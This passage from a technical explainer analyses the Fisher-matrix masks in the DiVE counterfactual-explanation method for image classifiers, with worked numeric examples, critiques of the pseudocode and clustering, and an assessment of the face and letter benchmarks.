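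Rodríguez and colleagues define F as an average over images, but the pseudocode in their supplement computes F(z) from the latent vector of the one image to be explained. If the user follows the pseudocode literally, the matrix has rank one and its off-diagonal entries are products of the sensitivities. Those entries then add no evidence about which factors belong together, although the method's spectral clustering uses them to group factors.

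### A worked example with four factors

This example uses a smile classifier, a decoder with four factors (mouth width, mouth-corner height, hair colour and glasses) and a data set of two images. The classifier assigns a smile probability of 0.5 to image A and 0.98 to image B. Only hair colour and glasses have different effects in the two images.

| | Mouth width | Mouth-corner height | Hair colour | Glasses |
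|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient, image A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logit gradient, image B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal of F(z), image A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Diagonal of F(z), image B | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Diagonal of averaged F | 0.539 | 0.135 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Mean squared logit sensitivity | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared probability sensitivity | 0.126 | 0.031 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 |

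All three averages rank the two mouth factors highest. Mean squared logit sensitivity is four times as large for glasses as for hair colour, but F is about three times as large for hair colour as for glasses. They differ because F weights each image by p(1 − p). Hair colour matters in image A, where the weight is 0.25, and glasses matter in image B, where it is 0.0196. Glasses would equal hair colour in F if their logit gradient in image B were about 1.8 instead of 1.

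The squared probability gradient contains the factor p²(1 − p)², so it discounts confident images more than F does, and hair colour scores about 40 times higher than glasses. F lies between this measure, which gives confident images almost no weight, and one that weights confident and undecided images equally.

F is the right measure of how much a small change in a factor alters the classifier's output probabilities across the data set. Logit sensitivity ranks the factors more usefully for a counterfactual of image B, which has to lower the logit from 3.89 to 0 to change the decision. If the gradient stays constant, moving the glasses factor by −3.89 would do this, but no change in hair colour would.

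#### Factors that act together

The off-diagonal entries of F are averages of p(1 − p)gⱼgₖ. An entry is large and positive if the two factors move the output strongly in the same direction in the same images, and negative if they move it in opposite directions. In the example, the entry is 0.270 for mouth width and mouth-corner height and 0.020 for mouth width and glasses. It is zero for hair colour and glasses because the output never responds to both in the same image.

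These entries measure how much more divergence a joint step causes than the separate steps combined. Raising mouth width by 0.1 causes an average divergence of about 0.0027, and raising mouth-corner height by 0.1 causes 0.0007. Raising both causes 0.0061, nearly twice the sum, because the divergence grows with the square of the logit change.

A large entry therefore shows that two factors "act together" only in a limited sense. The logit could be a plain sum, 2 × width + 1 × height, in which neither factor alters the effect of the other, and the entry would still be large. A zero entry doesn't prove that two factors are unrelated either, because the positive and negative products can cancel if the factors push the logit in the same direction for half the images and in opposite directions for the rest.

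It also helps to divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two corresponding diagonal entries, as when converting a covariance into a correlation. The result is 1 for the two mouth factors, 0.96 for mouth width and hair colour, and 0.27 for mouth width and glasses. Hair colour appears almost as closely tied to mouth width as mouth-corner height is, but only because image A dominates the average. For a single image, every pair of factors with nonzero gradients would have a value of exactly 1 or −1.

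### The Fisher–Rao metric, pulled back

The formula ½εᵀFε looks like a squared distance, and the Fisher–Rao metric from differential geometry makes this precise. The metric measures the length of a small move between a classifier's possible output distributions by how much the distribution changes. For a yes-or-no output with probability p of yes, a small change dp has squared length dp²/(p(1 − p)).

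The same change in probability therefore covers a larger Fisher–Rao distance near certainty than near 0.5. If we plot each distribution as the point (√p, √(1 − p)) on a quarter circle, the distance between two distributions is proportional to the angle between their points. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 covers 2.9 degrees, and going from 0.93 to 0.98 covers 7.2 degrees.

Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, show how to carry this metric into a latent space. Let h be the network that turns z into the parameters of a distribution, J_h its Jacobian and I the Fisher–Rao matrix of that distribution. To find the length of a latent step ε, pass it through the network, which gives the parameter change J_h ε, and measure that change with I. The squared length is

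εᵀ J_hᵀ I J_h ε.

The matrix J_hᵀ I J_h is the pullback metric, and Arvanitidis and colleagues prove that it equals the Fisher matrix computed directly with respect to z. For the smile classifier, h is the decoder followed by the classifier, and the only parameter is p. The Jacobian of h is the row p(1 − p)gᵀ, and I is 1/(p(1 − p)). The product J_hᵀ I J_h is therefore p(1 − p)g gᵀ, the matrix derived above.

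The calculation also shows why F discounts confident images less than the probability gradient does. Near certainty, a latent step changes p very little, but the metric gives each small change in p a greater length, which partly offsets this.

One can also split the pullback at the image. If G(x) is the classifier's Fisher matrix with respect to the pixels, as Tron and colleagues compute it, and J is the Jacobian of the decoder D, then F(z) = Jᵀ G(D(z)) J. A factor scores highly only if it changes the image noticeably and the classifier responds to that change. A factor that the decoder barely uses scores low even if the classifier is very sensitive to the property it represents.

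Arvanitidis and colleagues pulled back the distribution over images that a VAE's decoder produces, rather than a classifier's output, so their metric measures how much the picture changes. It is positive definite (every step has a positive length) provided that every small latent step changes the distribution. A two-class classifier cannot meet this condition because it reduces the whole latent vector to one probability. In image A, widening the mouth by a small amount and lowering its corners by twice that amount leaves the logit unchanged to first order. This step has zero length under F, although a viewer would see a different mouth. F is therefore a degenerate metric, which causes difficulties for searches that use its inverse to choose their steps.

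Their paper also gives a way to estimate F when a classifier provides probabilities but no gradients. To estimate a factor's diagonal entry, we move that factor by a small amount δ, compute the divergence between the original and new outputs, and multiply it by 2/δ². In image A, moving mouth width by 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.998, and the true entry is 1. To estimate the off-diagonal entry for two factors, we move both by δ, subtract their separate divergences from the joint one, and divide by δ². In an experiment with a decoder for human poses, Arvanitidis and colleagues found that the estimates had larger errors at the edge of the region covered by data, and some estimated matrices had a negative determinant, which a true metric cannot have.

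### Hard cases for the ranking

#### Rescaled and rotated axes

The diagonal of F depends on the units of the latent factors. Suppose a second decoder produces the same images, but one unit of its hair-colour factor equals ten units of the old one. The gradient for hair colour is then ten times larger, and its entry in F is a hundred times larger, at 3.1 instead of 0.031. Hair colour would move from third place to first, although the classifier and the images are the same. Any particular change of hair colour would still cause the same divergence, because the step that produces it is ten times shorter.

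A VAE limits this problem because its loss pulls every factor towards a variance of 1, which a plain autoencoder's loss does not do. A simple correction is to multiply each diagonal entry by the variance of that factor over the data. The entry then measures the effect of a typical difference between images rather than the effect of one unit.

Rotation is harder to correct. In the earlier example with s = 2z₁, where only the smile matters, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the diagonal of F at p = 0.5 from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so both axes appear equally influential. The off-diagonal entry of −0.5 shows that the diagonal alone is misleading. The eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue still points along the original smile axis, because its coordinates change to match the new axes.

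Ranking eigenvectors instead of factors would avoid the dependence on rotation, although rescaling would still change the eigenvectors. It would also give up the idea that each direction controls one property. In the four-factor example, the leading eigenvector is about (0.88, 0.44, 0.20, 0.03), so a step along it changes the mouth and the hair together. Rodríguez and colleagues keep to the axes and acknowledge that their approach relies on a properly disentangled representation. They say it can tolerate a small amount of entanglement, with some loss of interpretability, but would fail to produce sparse explanations if the generator were heavily entangled.

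#### Saturated classifiers

As p approaches 0 or 1, p(1 − p) approaches zero and the image contributes almost nothing to the average. How many images are affected depends partly on the classifier's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, multiplying all logits by 5 changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5, but it moves image B's probability so close to 1 that the score for glasses in F falls from about a third of hair colour's score to less than a ten-millionth of it. Two classifiers that make identical decisions can therefore rank factors differently.

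Logit sensitivity avoids this effect of the final sigmoid, but neither measure helps if the logit itself is flat, for instance because the relevant units in the network no longer react to small changes. Rodríguez and colleagues mention gradient saturation as a known source of bias in gradient-based heat maps, and F relies on the same kind of gradient.

The usual formula for the matrix also causes numerical problems because, as Tron and colleagues point out, it divides by the class probabilities, some of which are almost zero for a well-trained network. Writing the matrix in terms of the logits, as in p(1 − p)g gᵀ, removes the division.

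#### Effects that need a large move

A factor can change the decision even if its gradient is zero. Suppose that tinting glasses has no effect on the logit until the lenses hide the eyes, after which the logit falls by 4 per unit. For a face with clear lenses, two units short of this threshold, the derivative is zero, and so is the factor's entry in F. Yet moving the factor by three units would lower the logit by 4. Drawing several latent vectors from the encoder's cloud detects this effect only if some of them reach the threshold.

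Two factors can also hide each other's influence. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe a classifier that uses a painting's beauty and historical value to predict whether it will sell at auction. If either quality is enough, a small change to a painting with plenty of both has no effect on the prediction, so F assigns almost no influence to either factor. Only a large reduction in both would reveal that they matter.

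The mutual information that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues maximise covers a factor's whole range, so it can detect a single factor that affects the output only past a threshold, which a gradient can miss. But estimating it requires many decoded images, whereas a gradient requires one. Another option is to decode an edit of realistic size for each factor and record the change in the output.

#### Averages that misdescribe one image

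Even a correct average can misrank the factors for the image a user wants explained. In the worked example, averaged F ranks hair colour above glasses, but for image B, hair colour has no effect, at least to first order, and glasses have a clear one. A user who relied on the average to decide which factor to vary after the two mouth factors would therefore choose hair colour instead of glasses.

The problem is worse for factors that matter in only a minority of images. Suppose p = 0.5 for every image, glasses have a logit gradient of 2 in one image out of twenty and 0 in the rest, and hair colour has a gradient of 0.5 in all of them. The entry for glasses is then 0.05 and the entry for hair colour is 0.063, so glasses rank lower even though their effect is four times as strong in the images where they have one. A bias that affects only a small group of people could easily follow this pattern.

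Computing F for the image alone removes the influence of other images, but F then has rank one again and gives the ordinary ranking by sensitivity. Averaging over latent vectors from the image's own cloud is a compromise. These vectors stay close to the image, and averaging over them can raise the rank of F if the gradient varies within the cloud. The increase may be small, since neighbouring latent vectors tend to have similar gradients.

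## Fixing the most influential factors during the search

Rodríguez and colleagues hold the factors at the top of the ranking fixed and search among the rest, although changing the top factors would be the quickest way to change the classifier's decision. Their method, Diverse Valuable Explanations (DiVE), returns several counterfactuals for each image. They call a counterfactual valuable if it is valid, proximal, sparse and not trivial.

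### Why searches return trivial counterfactuals

A broader grin, the earlier example of a trivial counterfactual, is often the smallest change that flips a smile classifier's decision. Suppose that, for one face, the classifier's logit has a gradient of 2 for mouth width, 1 for mouth-corner height and 0.5 for hair colour. Raising the logit by 2 then takes one unit of mouth width, two units of mouth-corner height or four units of hair colour. A penalty on the total latent change is therefore lowest for mouth width. A penalty on pixel changes usually favours mouth width too, because a mouth covers fewer pixels than hair. These penalties keep a counterfactual close to the original, but they also steer it towards the labelled attribute.

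Such a counterfactual confirms that the classifier responds to smiles, but it does not explain the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier labels an obviously smiling face "not smiling", widening the smile may correct the label without showing what went wrong. Rodríguez and colleagues contrast this with a counterfactual that changes only skin colour, which would reveal a racial bias that the developer could address.

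### The three losses

DiVE searches for n perturbations ε₁, …, εₙ together, and each one decodes to its own image x̃ᵢ = D(z + εᵢ). The search minimises

L = Σᵢ L_CF(εᵢ) + λ Σᵢ L_prox(εᵢ) + α L_div(ε₁, …, εₙ).

The counterfactual loss L_CF is the cross-entropy between the desired probability ỹ and the classifier's output:

L_CF(ε) = −[ ỹ ln f(x̃) + (1 − ỹ) ln(1 − f(x̃)) ].

When ỹ = 1, the loss is −log f, as in the earlier smile example. The target can also lie between 0 and 1. When ỹ = 0.7, the loss is lowest at f = 0.7.

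The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign. Without it, the loss for ỹ = 1 would be ln f, and minimising it would lower f, moving the classifier away from the requested decision. Rodríguez and colleagues call the term a binary cross-entropy, so they evidently intended the minus sign.

The proximity loss is the distance term from the same smile example:

L_prox(ε) = ‖x − x̃‖₁ + γ‖ε‖₁.

The latent part, which is meant to keep the perturbation sparse, is weak at the settings Rodríguez and colleagues tried. With their largest values, λ = 0.001 and γ = 1, changing a factor by a whole unit adds only 0.001 to the total loss. The image part sums over 49,152 values for a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, so an average change of 0.01 per value adds about 0.49 after weighting by λ.

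The diversity loss keeps the n counterfactuals from being copies of one another. It compares the directions of every pair of perturbations:

L_div = √( Σ_{i≠j} cos²(εᵢ, εⱼ) ).

The penalty is zero when all the perturbations are perpendicular. Because the formula squares the cosines, it penalises opposite directions as heavily as identical ones. Microsoft's *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE) for ML* presents an earlier method that obtains diversity from determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items. Rodríguez and colleagues object that DiCE changes the observed features directly and does nothing to avoid trivial explanations.

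The diversity loss used by Rodríguez and colleagues does not prevent trivial counterfactuals either. A perturbation that only widens the mouth is perpendicular to one that only raises its corners, so the pair has a diversity loss of zero even though both counterfactuals are trivial. They acknowledge this problem and add the masks to address it.

### The search loop

The decoder is a β-TCVAE with 128 latent factors. Its reconstruction error compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images, instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. The masked search changes the basic latent search in five ways:

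1. Before the first step, compute the Fisher matrix F and derive from it one mask mᵢ for each perturbation.
2. Fill every εᵢ with small random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.01, instead of zeros.
3. Decode the images D(z + mᵢ ∘ εᵢ), where ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so a factor with a zero in the mask keeps its original value.
4. Update every εᵢ with Adam, a variant of gradient descent.
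5. Stop when f is within a chosen margin of ỹ, or after 20 steps.

The random start is needed because the cosine of two zero vectors is undefined, and identical perturbations would receive identical gradients. Rodríguez and colleagues report that 20 steps are enough to find more than 90% of the counterfactuals.

The pseudocode differs from this description in two places. It gives only the diversity loss where the total loss is evidently intended, and it adds the gradient to ε where a minimisation should subtract it. Adding the gradient would cancel the missing minus sign in the counterfactual loss, but it would also make the search increase the distance from the original. The stated aims fit only a cross-entropy with its minus sign and a descent step on the total loss.

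Adam also affects which factors change. It divides each factor's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so at first every factor with a nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step in the example above raises the logit by about 0.2 through mouth width, 0.1 through mouth-corner height and 0.05 through hair colour. The two mouth factors still account for 86% of the increase, compared with 95% under plain gradient descent, but hair colour moves as far as each of them in latent units. No factor can move much further than two units in 20 such steps, so the search can't find an effect that begins only after a larger move.

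### Random, sorted and clustered masks

Rodríguez and colleagues compare three kinds of mask. Random masks serve as a control, because restricting the search might help even if the ranking were useless. For sorted masks, they order the factors by the diagonal of F and cut the list into n equal chunks. For clustered masks, they use the whole matrix to group factors that influence the output together.

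The paper's main text and supplement define the sorted masks in conflicting ways. In the main text, each perturbation changes only the factors in its own chunk. In the supplement's equation, each perturbation keeps those factors fixed and may change all the other factors. With 128 factors and four perturbations, each perturbation can change 32 factors according to the main text and 96 according to the supplement.

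The number of explanations likely to be trivial depends on whether each perturbation changes only one factor or fixes one factor. Suppose the ranking is mouth width, mouth-corner height, hair colour and glasses, and the user asks for four explanations. If each perturbation changes only one factor, two of the four don't change the mouth. If each perturbation fixes one factor, all four can still change at least one mouth factor, so all four could be trivial. With only two explanations, the two cases give the same pair in reverse order.

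The supplement's equation is probably intentional. According to the text after it, fixing the first chunk gives the explanations "most implicit" in the model and the data, and fixing the last gives more explicit ones. This fits the equation if the list starts with the most influential factor. But it contradicts the main text, and only the code could show which version produced the results. Either way, the aim is to obtain at least one counterfactual that leaves the most influential factors unchanged.

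The main text makes clear that, for clustered masks, the entries equal to 1 in mask mᵢ mark the factors in cluster i, which are the only ones the perturbation can change. Rodríguez and colleagues note that these masks effectively replace the diversity loss, since perturbations with no factor in common are always perpendicular. If each of four perturbations instead fixed one chunk, any two would share 64 free factors and might not be perpendicular.

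The two accounts also imply very different controls. Suppose three of the 128 factors describe the smile and the random masks use four chunks of 32. A given chunk has about a 42% chance of containing none of the three and about a 1.5% chance of containing all three, in which case fixing it would fix the whole smile.

### Clustering a small matrix

Suppose a smile classifier depends on four latent factors: mouth width, mouth-corner height, lens tint and frame thickness. It gives every image a probability of 0.5. The gradient of its logit with respect to these factors is (2, 1, 0, 0) for half the images and (0.4, 0, 1.6, 0.8) for the other half. The matrix F is the average, over all images, of 0.25 times the outer product of each gradient with itself.

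| | Mouth width | Mouth-corner height | Lens tint | Frame thickness | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth width | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mouth-corner height | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Lens tint | 0.08 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Frame thickness | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Sorting by the diagonal puts mouth width first, then lens tint, mouth-corner height and frame thickness. Splitting this list into two chunks of two pairs mouth width with lens tint, and mouth-corner height with frame thickness. Each chunk contains a mouth factor, so both explanations could be trivial. Rodríguez and colleagues introduced clustering because sorting can split the factors of a trivial attribute across chunks.

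Spectral clustering treats each entry of F as the strength of a link and looks for groups with weak links between them. One way to score a split is the normalised cut, which divides the total strength of the links between the two groups by each group's row sums and adds the two results. When the mouth factors are split from the glasses factors, the links between the groups total 0.12 and the row sums are 1.265 and 0.84, so the score is 0.12/1.265 + 0.12/0.84, or about 0.24. The split that sorting produces scores about 1.00, which is much worse.

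There are too many ways to split 128 factors to try them all, so the algorithm uses eigenvectors:

1. Divide each row of F by its sum.
2. Discard the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix, because all its entries are equal.
3. Take the next eigenvector, which here is about (1, 1.51, −1.73, −1.73).
4. Group the factors whose entries are similar.

The mouth factors have positive entries and the glasses factors have negative ones. The masks are therefore (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the second perturbation cannot change the mouth. Finding more groups requires more eigenvectors.

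#### Negative entries

Links normally have positive strengths, but off-diagonal entries of F can be negative, and Rodríguez and colleagues do not state how they handle such entries. Negative entries can arise from an arbitrary choice in the decoder. A VAE's prior is symmetric, so a decoder in which higher values of the first factor narrow the mouth would be just as good. F would then contain −0.25, −0.08 and −0.04 in place of the positive entries for mouth width. The row sum for mouth-corner height would be −0.125, and the normalised cut would be meaningless.

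Replacing negative entries with zero would leave mouth width and mouth-corner height with no links to any other factor, and the algorithm could just as easily group mouth-corner height with the glasses. Taking absolute values restores the original matrix and the original groups, so it is the most sensible reading of the method. Anyone reimplementing DiVE has to make this choice deliberately. In scikit-learn's *Algorithms for spectral clustering*, for example, the parameter check covers the matrix's type but not the signs of its entries.

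#### A matrix from one image

If F comes from a single latent vector, as in the pseudocode, the normalised cut confirms that its off-diagonal entries are no help in grouping factors. With absolute values, the link between factors j and k is then proportional to |gⱼ||gₖ|. Let A and B be the sums of |g| over two groups. The links between the groups are proportional to AB, and the groups' row sums to A(A + B) and B(A + B). The normalised cut is therefore

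B/(A + B) + A/(A + B) = 1

for every possible split. No grouping is better than any other, and the result depends on rounding errors or on the algorithm's random start. The clustering makes sense only if F is an average over images or latent vectors with different gradients.

### The argument for fixing the top factors

The case for masking rests on four claims:

1. The most influential factors carry the labelled attribute.
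2. Fixing those factors fixes the attribute in the image.
3. If the decision still changes, the classifier has responded to a spurious cue.
4. The change in the decision does not come from errors made by the decoder.

Each of the four claims can fail separately, but if they all hold, a counterfactual that leaves the most influential factors unchanged shows the user something that the classifier should not be using.

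#### Do the top factors carry the attribute?

Rodríguez and colleagues claim only that the most influential factors are likely to be related to the main attribute. This is reasonable for an accurate classifier trained on varied data. If smiles occur with every hair colour, age and style of glasses, a smile classifier has to rely mainly on the mouth to do well. But the ranking also depends on the units of the latent factors and on which images are used to compute the average influence.

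Another difficulty is that the number of fixed factors depends on how many explanations the user requests, not on how many factors describe a smile. For n explanations, each chunk contains 128/n factors. That is 64 factors for two explanations and eight or nine for 15, the most that Rodríguez and colleagues tried. Suppose the top three factors describe the smile and the tenth describes a spurious cue. A mask that fixes the top 64 factors also fixes the cue, so the search can't reveal it, while a mask that fixes the top eight leaves the cue free to change.

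#### Does fixing the factors fix the attribute?

Fixing the top factors does not keep the smile constant if a lower-ranked factor also controls part of it, or if the factors are entangled.

The earlier example with rotated axes shows how misleading the result can be. Only the smile affects the logit there, but the rotated factors u₁ and u₂ each mix the smile with hair colour. If the mask fixes u₁, lowering u₂ by 1.41 widens the smile by one unit, which raises the logit by 2, but it also darkens the hair. A user who believed that the mask had fixed the smile would wrongly attribute the higher logit to hair colour.

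The method therefore depends on the assumption that independent latent factors cause the image. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that these factors cannot be identified in general, and rely on the β-TCVAE's inductive biases to find an approximation that works in practice. *XposedMIA* (2026), a paper on using explanations to find out whether an image was in a classifier's training data, describes the masks as discouraging trivial counterfactuals. This is more accurate than the original claim that the masks prevent them.

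The user can still check each image. If a person or an oracle sees the same expression in the counterfactual as in the original, the mask has worked for that image, regardless of the state of the latent space. Rodríguez and colleagues use an oracle this way, counting an explanation as successful if the classifier and the oracle disagree about the altered image.

#### Does a changed decision reveal a spurious cue?

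A smile classifier's decision can change for reasons other than a spurious cue, even if the mouth stays the same. A smile also narrows the eyes and raises the cheeks, and a classifier that responds to these changes is using real evidence of a smile. The counterfactual might also cover the mouth, for example with a scarf, which Rodríguez and colleagues mention as something that could confuse a smile classifier. A classifier that then changes its answer may have lost the evidence it needs, which is a different fault from treating scarves as a sign of unhappiness.

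Many faint changes can also add up to an adversarial example. Suppose the mask leaves 96 factors free, and each has a logit gradient of only 0.1. Moving each factor half a unit in the direction that increases the logit raises it by 4.8 in total, enough to take f from 0.1 to 0.93. The latent penalty for all these moves is at most 0.048, while the counterfactual loss falls from 2.30 to 0.07. A viewer might see no clear difference between the images, and an oracle would still classify the face as not smiling. The explanation would count as successful even though it doesn't reveal any cue the classifier uses.

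Fixing the strongest factors makes this more likely because the search then has to combine weaker ones. A simple test is to undo the changes one at a time. If restoring the original hair colour also restores the original decision, hair colour mattered. If no single change makes a difference, the user has not found a specific cue. Clustered masks reduce the problem because each perturbation has fewer factors to combine.

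#### Did the decoder cause the change?

The classifier f can give the photograph x and its reconstruction D(z) different labels before the search begins. Suppose f is 0.2 for the photograph and 0.6 for the reconstruction. With a threshold of 0.5, an almost unchanged latent vector would already produce a "counterfactual". Rodríguez and colleagues' pseudocode takes the original output from the photograph, so that step would not reveal the problem. Checking before the search that f gives D(z) the same label as x would catch it.

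The proximity loss adds a subtler error because it compares the counterfactual with the photograph rather than with the reconstruction. If the reconstructed hair is slightly too dark, lightening it reduces this loss regardless of the effect on the classifier's output. The user might then mistake this correction for part of the explanation. Measuring the distance from the reconstruction, D(z), would avoid this.

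The decoder can also change two attributes together, as with make-up and hair in the earlier audit of a smile classifier. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that a generator trained on biased data may produce biased counterfactuals. For example, moving the hair-colour factor might also change the mouth slightly. An oracle may miss such a small change, so even if it classifies the expression as the same, the decoder's change to the mouth could have altered the classifier's prediction.

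### When the spurious cue ranks first

A badly biased classifier is the hardest case for the method. Suppose every man in the training data smiles and no woman does, a bias that Rodríguez and colleagues built into one of their test classifiers. A classifier can then label the training images correctly from gender alone. Let its logit be s = smile + 3 × gender, where a higher gender value makes the face look more male. F gives gender nine times the score of smiling, so the spurious cue ranks first.

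An unsmiling woman's face might have a logit of −3. Moving the gender factor by one unit would bring the logit to 0 and expose the bias. If the mask fixes gender, the search has to widen the smile by three units instead. The result is a broad grin, a trivial counterfactual that leads the user to miss the bias and conclude that the classifier responds to smiles as it should.

The best reply is that clustering keeps the top factors, because every group gets its own explanation, including the most influential group. If gender and smiling fall into different groups, one counterfactual changes only gender. The classifier then predicts a smile where the oracle does not, so the explanation counts as non-trivial even though it changes a highly ranked factor. The sorted masks in the main text have the same advantage if gender and smiling are in different chunks.

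This reply assumes that F can separate the two factors. In the example, the logit gradient is (1, 3) for every image, so even an average over the whole data set has rank one, and every split scores 1. The algorithm might group gender and smiling together. Adam would initially move both at the same speed, and a change of 0.75 units in each would bring the logit to 0. The counterfactual would show a more masculine face with a wider smile. If the oracle also detected a smile, the explanation would count as trivial, even though gender accounted for three quarters of the change in the logit.

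Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. The method gives each group only one explanation, so it can miss important biases even with a perfectly disentangled decoder. They suggest using more groups or several explanations per group. With as many groups as possible, each search would free only one factor. The gender factor would then change the decision without a change in the smile confusing the result, but the user would have to run and inspect up to 128 searches.

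## What the experiments on fixed factors found

In 2021, Rodríguez and colleagues tested their masks on photographs of faces and small images of letters. On faces, clustered masks produced the largest share of non-trivial counterfactuals. But sorted masks did no better than an unmasked search in one comparison, and human judges found only small differences between the methods.

The tests include two older methods, xGEM+ and Progressive Exaggeration (PE). xGEM+ runs the xGEMs search with DiVE's network architecture. PE trains a GAN to redraw a photograph so that the classifier gives it a requested probability.

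### How the benchmark defines success

The face benchmark uses 320 images from CelebA's validation set. Rodríguez and colleagues chose four images for each attribute, two that the classifier labelled correctly and two that it got wrong. In each pair, the classifier's confidence was 0.9 for one image and 0.1 for the other. Four images for each of CelebA's 40 attributes would total 160, and the paper does not explain the difference.

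The oracle is a face-recognition network trained on VGGFace2, a large set of face photographs. Rodríguez and colleagues expected it to share few of the classifier's biases because it was trained on a different task, with about ten times as much data. A counterfactual succeeds if the classifier and the oracle give different predictions about whether it shows the attribute. Its proximity is the similarity between the oracle's internal features for the original and for the counterfactual.

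The experiments consisted of 256 trials with different loss weights, learning rates, random seeds and numbers of explanations. Each method's score was its average over these trials, so it depends partly on how many poor settings the trials included. Sorted masks did better than both random masks and the unmasked search, and clustered masks did best.

The definition of success works well for images that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose it labels an unsmiling face "not smiling", and a change of hair colour switches that label to "smiling". The oracle should still label the face "not smiling", so the two labels differ and the counterfactual rightly counts as non-trivial.

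It works badly for the other half of the images. In the earlier example, the classifier labels a smiling man in sunglasses "not smiling". Removing the sunglasses corrects the classifier's label, which then matches the oracle's, so the counterfactual counts as a failure. Yet this is the kind of explanation that Rodríguez and colleagues set out to find. If the oracle were perfect, a method that always changed the decision without changing the attribute would succeed on every correctly labelled image and fail on every mislabelled one, for a score of 50%.

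### A test on unfamiliar letters

The second benchmark uses Synbols, a program that draws characters. Rodríguez and colleagues generated 100,000 black-and-white images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of 48 Latin characters in more than 1,000 fonts. They trained the autoencoder on 32 of the characters and searched for counterfactuals of the other 16.

They also planted a spurious cue, using a separate network to measure how similar the fonts looked and a clustering algorithm to sort them into 16 groups, one for each test character. Each character appeared only in its own group of fonts, so a classifier could recognise it by font instead of shape. A good counterfactual would thus change the style of a "c" until the classifier labelled it "w", while the oracle still labelled it "c".

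DiVE again outperformed xGEM+, and the versions with Fisher masks outperformed the rest. These results are useful evidence because the experimenters knew which cue the classifier could exploit. However, the test characters were not entirely new to the decoder, since seven of the 16 are accented letters such as "í" and "ô" whose base shapes and accents appeared in the training set in other combinations. Small black-and-white letters are also much easier to reconstruct than faces.

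### Results for "Young" and from human judges

Rodríguez and colleagues give exact figures for a classifier of the attribute "Young". They also asked 20 people to judge counterfactuals made from 160 photographs, four per attribute. The judges saw only counterfactuals that had changed the classifier's decision, and they said whether the attribute was present. A counterfactual counted as non-trivial if the judge and the classifier disagreed.

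| Method | Non-trivial according to the oracle, "Young" | Attributes changed, "Young" | Non-trivial according to people, all attributes | Correlation between oracle and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE | 5.12% | 3.74 | – | – |
| xGEM+ | 18.56% | 6.92 | 38.37% | 0.37 |
| xGEM+ with a disentangled VAE | 34.62% | 6.70 | – | – |
| DiVE, no mask | 43.51% | 4.81 | 38.65% | 0.25 |
| DiVE, random masks | – | – | 38.89% | 0.24 |
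| DiVE, sorted masks | 42.99% | 4.82 | 40.56% | 0.17 |
| DiVE, clustered masks | 51.07% | 4.58 | 41.90% | 0.23 |

For "Young", about three quarters of the gain from xGEM+ to clustered masks comes from changes that don't involve a Fisher mask. Giving xGEM+ a disentangled VAE adds 16 percentage points, and DiVE's other losses add nearly 9 more.

Sorted masks score half a point lower than no mask in these figures, although they improved the results in the main comparison. Rodríguez and colleagues write that both sets of figures lead to the same conclusions, which the data support for clustered masks but not for sorted ones.

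DiVE scored 7.6 percentage points higher with clustered masks than with no masks, but Rodríguez and colleagues report no margin of error. If each percentage came from 320 independent counterfactuals, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 points, so the gain would be just under two standard errors. The "Young" test also didn't include random masks, so it cannot show whether the gain came from the Fisher matrix or simply from dividing the factors into groups.

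The masks hardly affect sparsity. A counterfactual changes 4.81 attributes on average without a mask, 4.82 with sorted masks and 4.58 with clustered masks, as measured by the oracle. PE changes only 3.74, although Rodríguez and colleagues say that clustered masks change the fewest. PE also has by far the lowest share of non-trivial counterfactuals, so a method can produce sparse counterfactuals that are mostly trivial.

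The human study includes random masks, which perform almost exactly like no mask. Sorted masks do 1.7 points better than random ones, and clustered masks do 3.0 points better. One would expect this order if the Fisher matrix helps, but the differences are small. The correlations and p-values that Rodríguez and colleagues report imply roughly 150 to 200 judgements per method. With 180 judgements per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 5 points, so chance could easily produce the whole ranking.

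Participants also saw almost no difference between xGEM+ and unmasked DiVE, which are 25 points apart in the "Young" test. The human study covers all attributes, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from the "Young" test. It also has no baseline for how often people disagree with the classifier about unaltered photographs. Some CelebA labels, such as attractiveness, are matters of opinion, so part of the 38% to 42% may be unrelated to the counterfactuals.

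### How far the oracle can be trusted

The correlation between the oracle and the human judges ranges from 0.17 to 0.37. If the oracle and the judges each answered "yes" half the time, they would agree on about 59% to 69% of images, compared with 50% by guessing. Rodríguez and colleagues emphasise that the correlations are statistically significant. This means the oracle's answers are unlikely to be unrelated to the judges', but it does not show that the oracle is a good substitute for a person.

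If the oracle contradicted people at random on 40% of images, a method that produced only trivial counterfactuals would score 40%, and one that produced none would score 60%. A 7.6-point gap in the benchmark would then correspond to a real gap of 38 points, and a small sampling error could reverse the ranking of two methods.

The oracle can't be that unreliable for every attribute and method, because PE scored only 5% on "Young", and random errors on 40% of PE's images would have produced a much higher score. The human study was also a hard test, since the oracle was close to undecided, with a confidence of 0.4 or 0.6, on half of the source photographs.

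More seriously, the oracle's reliability may differ between methods. The correlation between its judgments and people's was 0.37 for xGEM+ but 0.17 for sorted masks. A higher benchmark score could therefore mean that a method finds more non-trivial counterfactuals, or that the oracle misclassifies more of its images. The benchmark is reasonable evidence for a large difference, such as the one between PE and DiVE, but weak evidence for a difference of a few points between masks.

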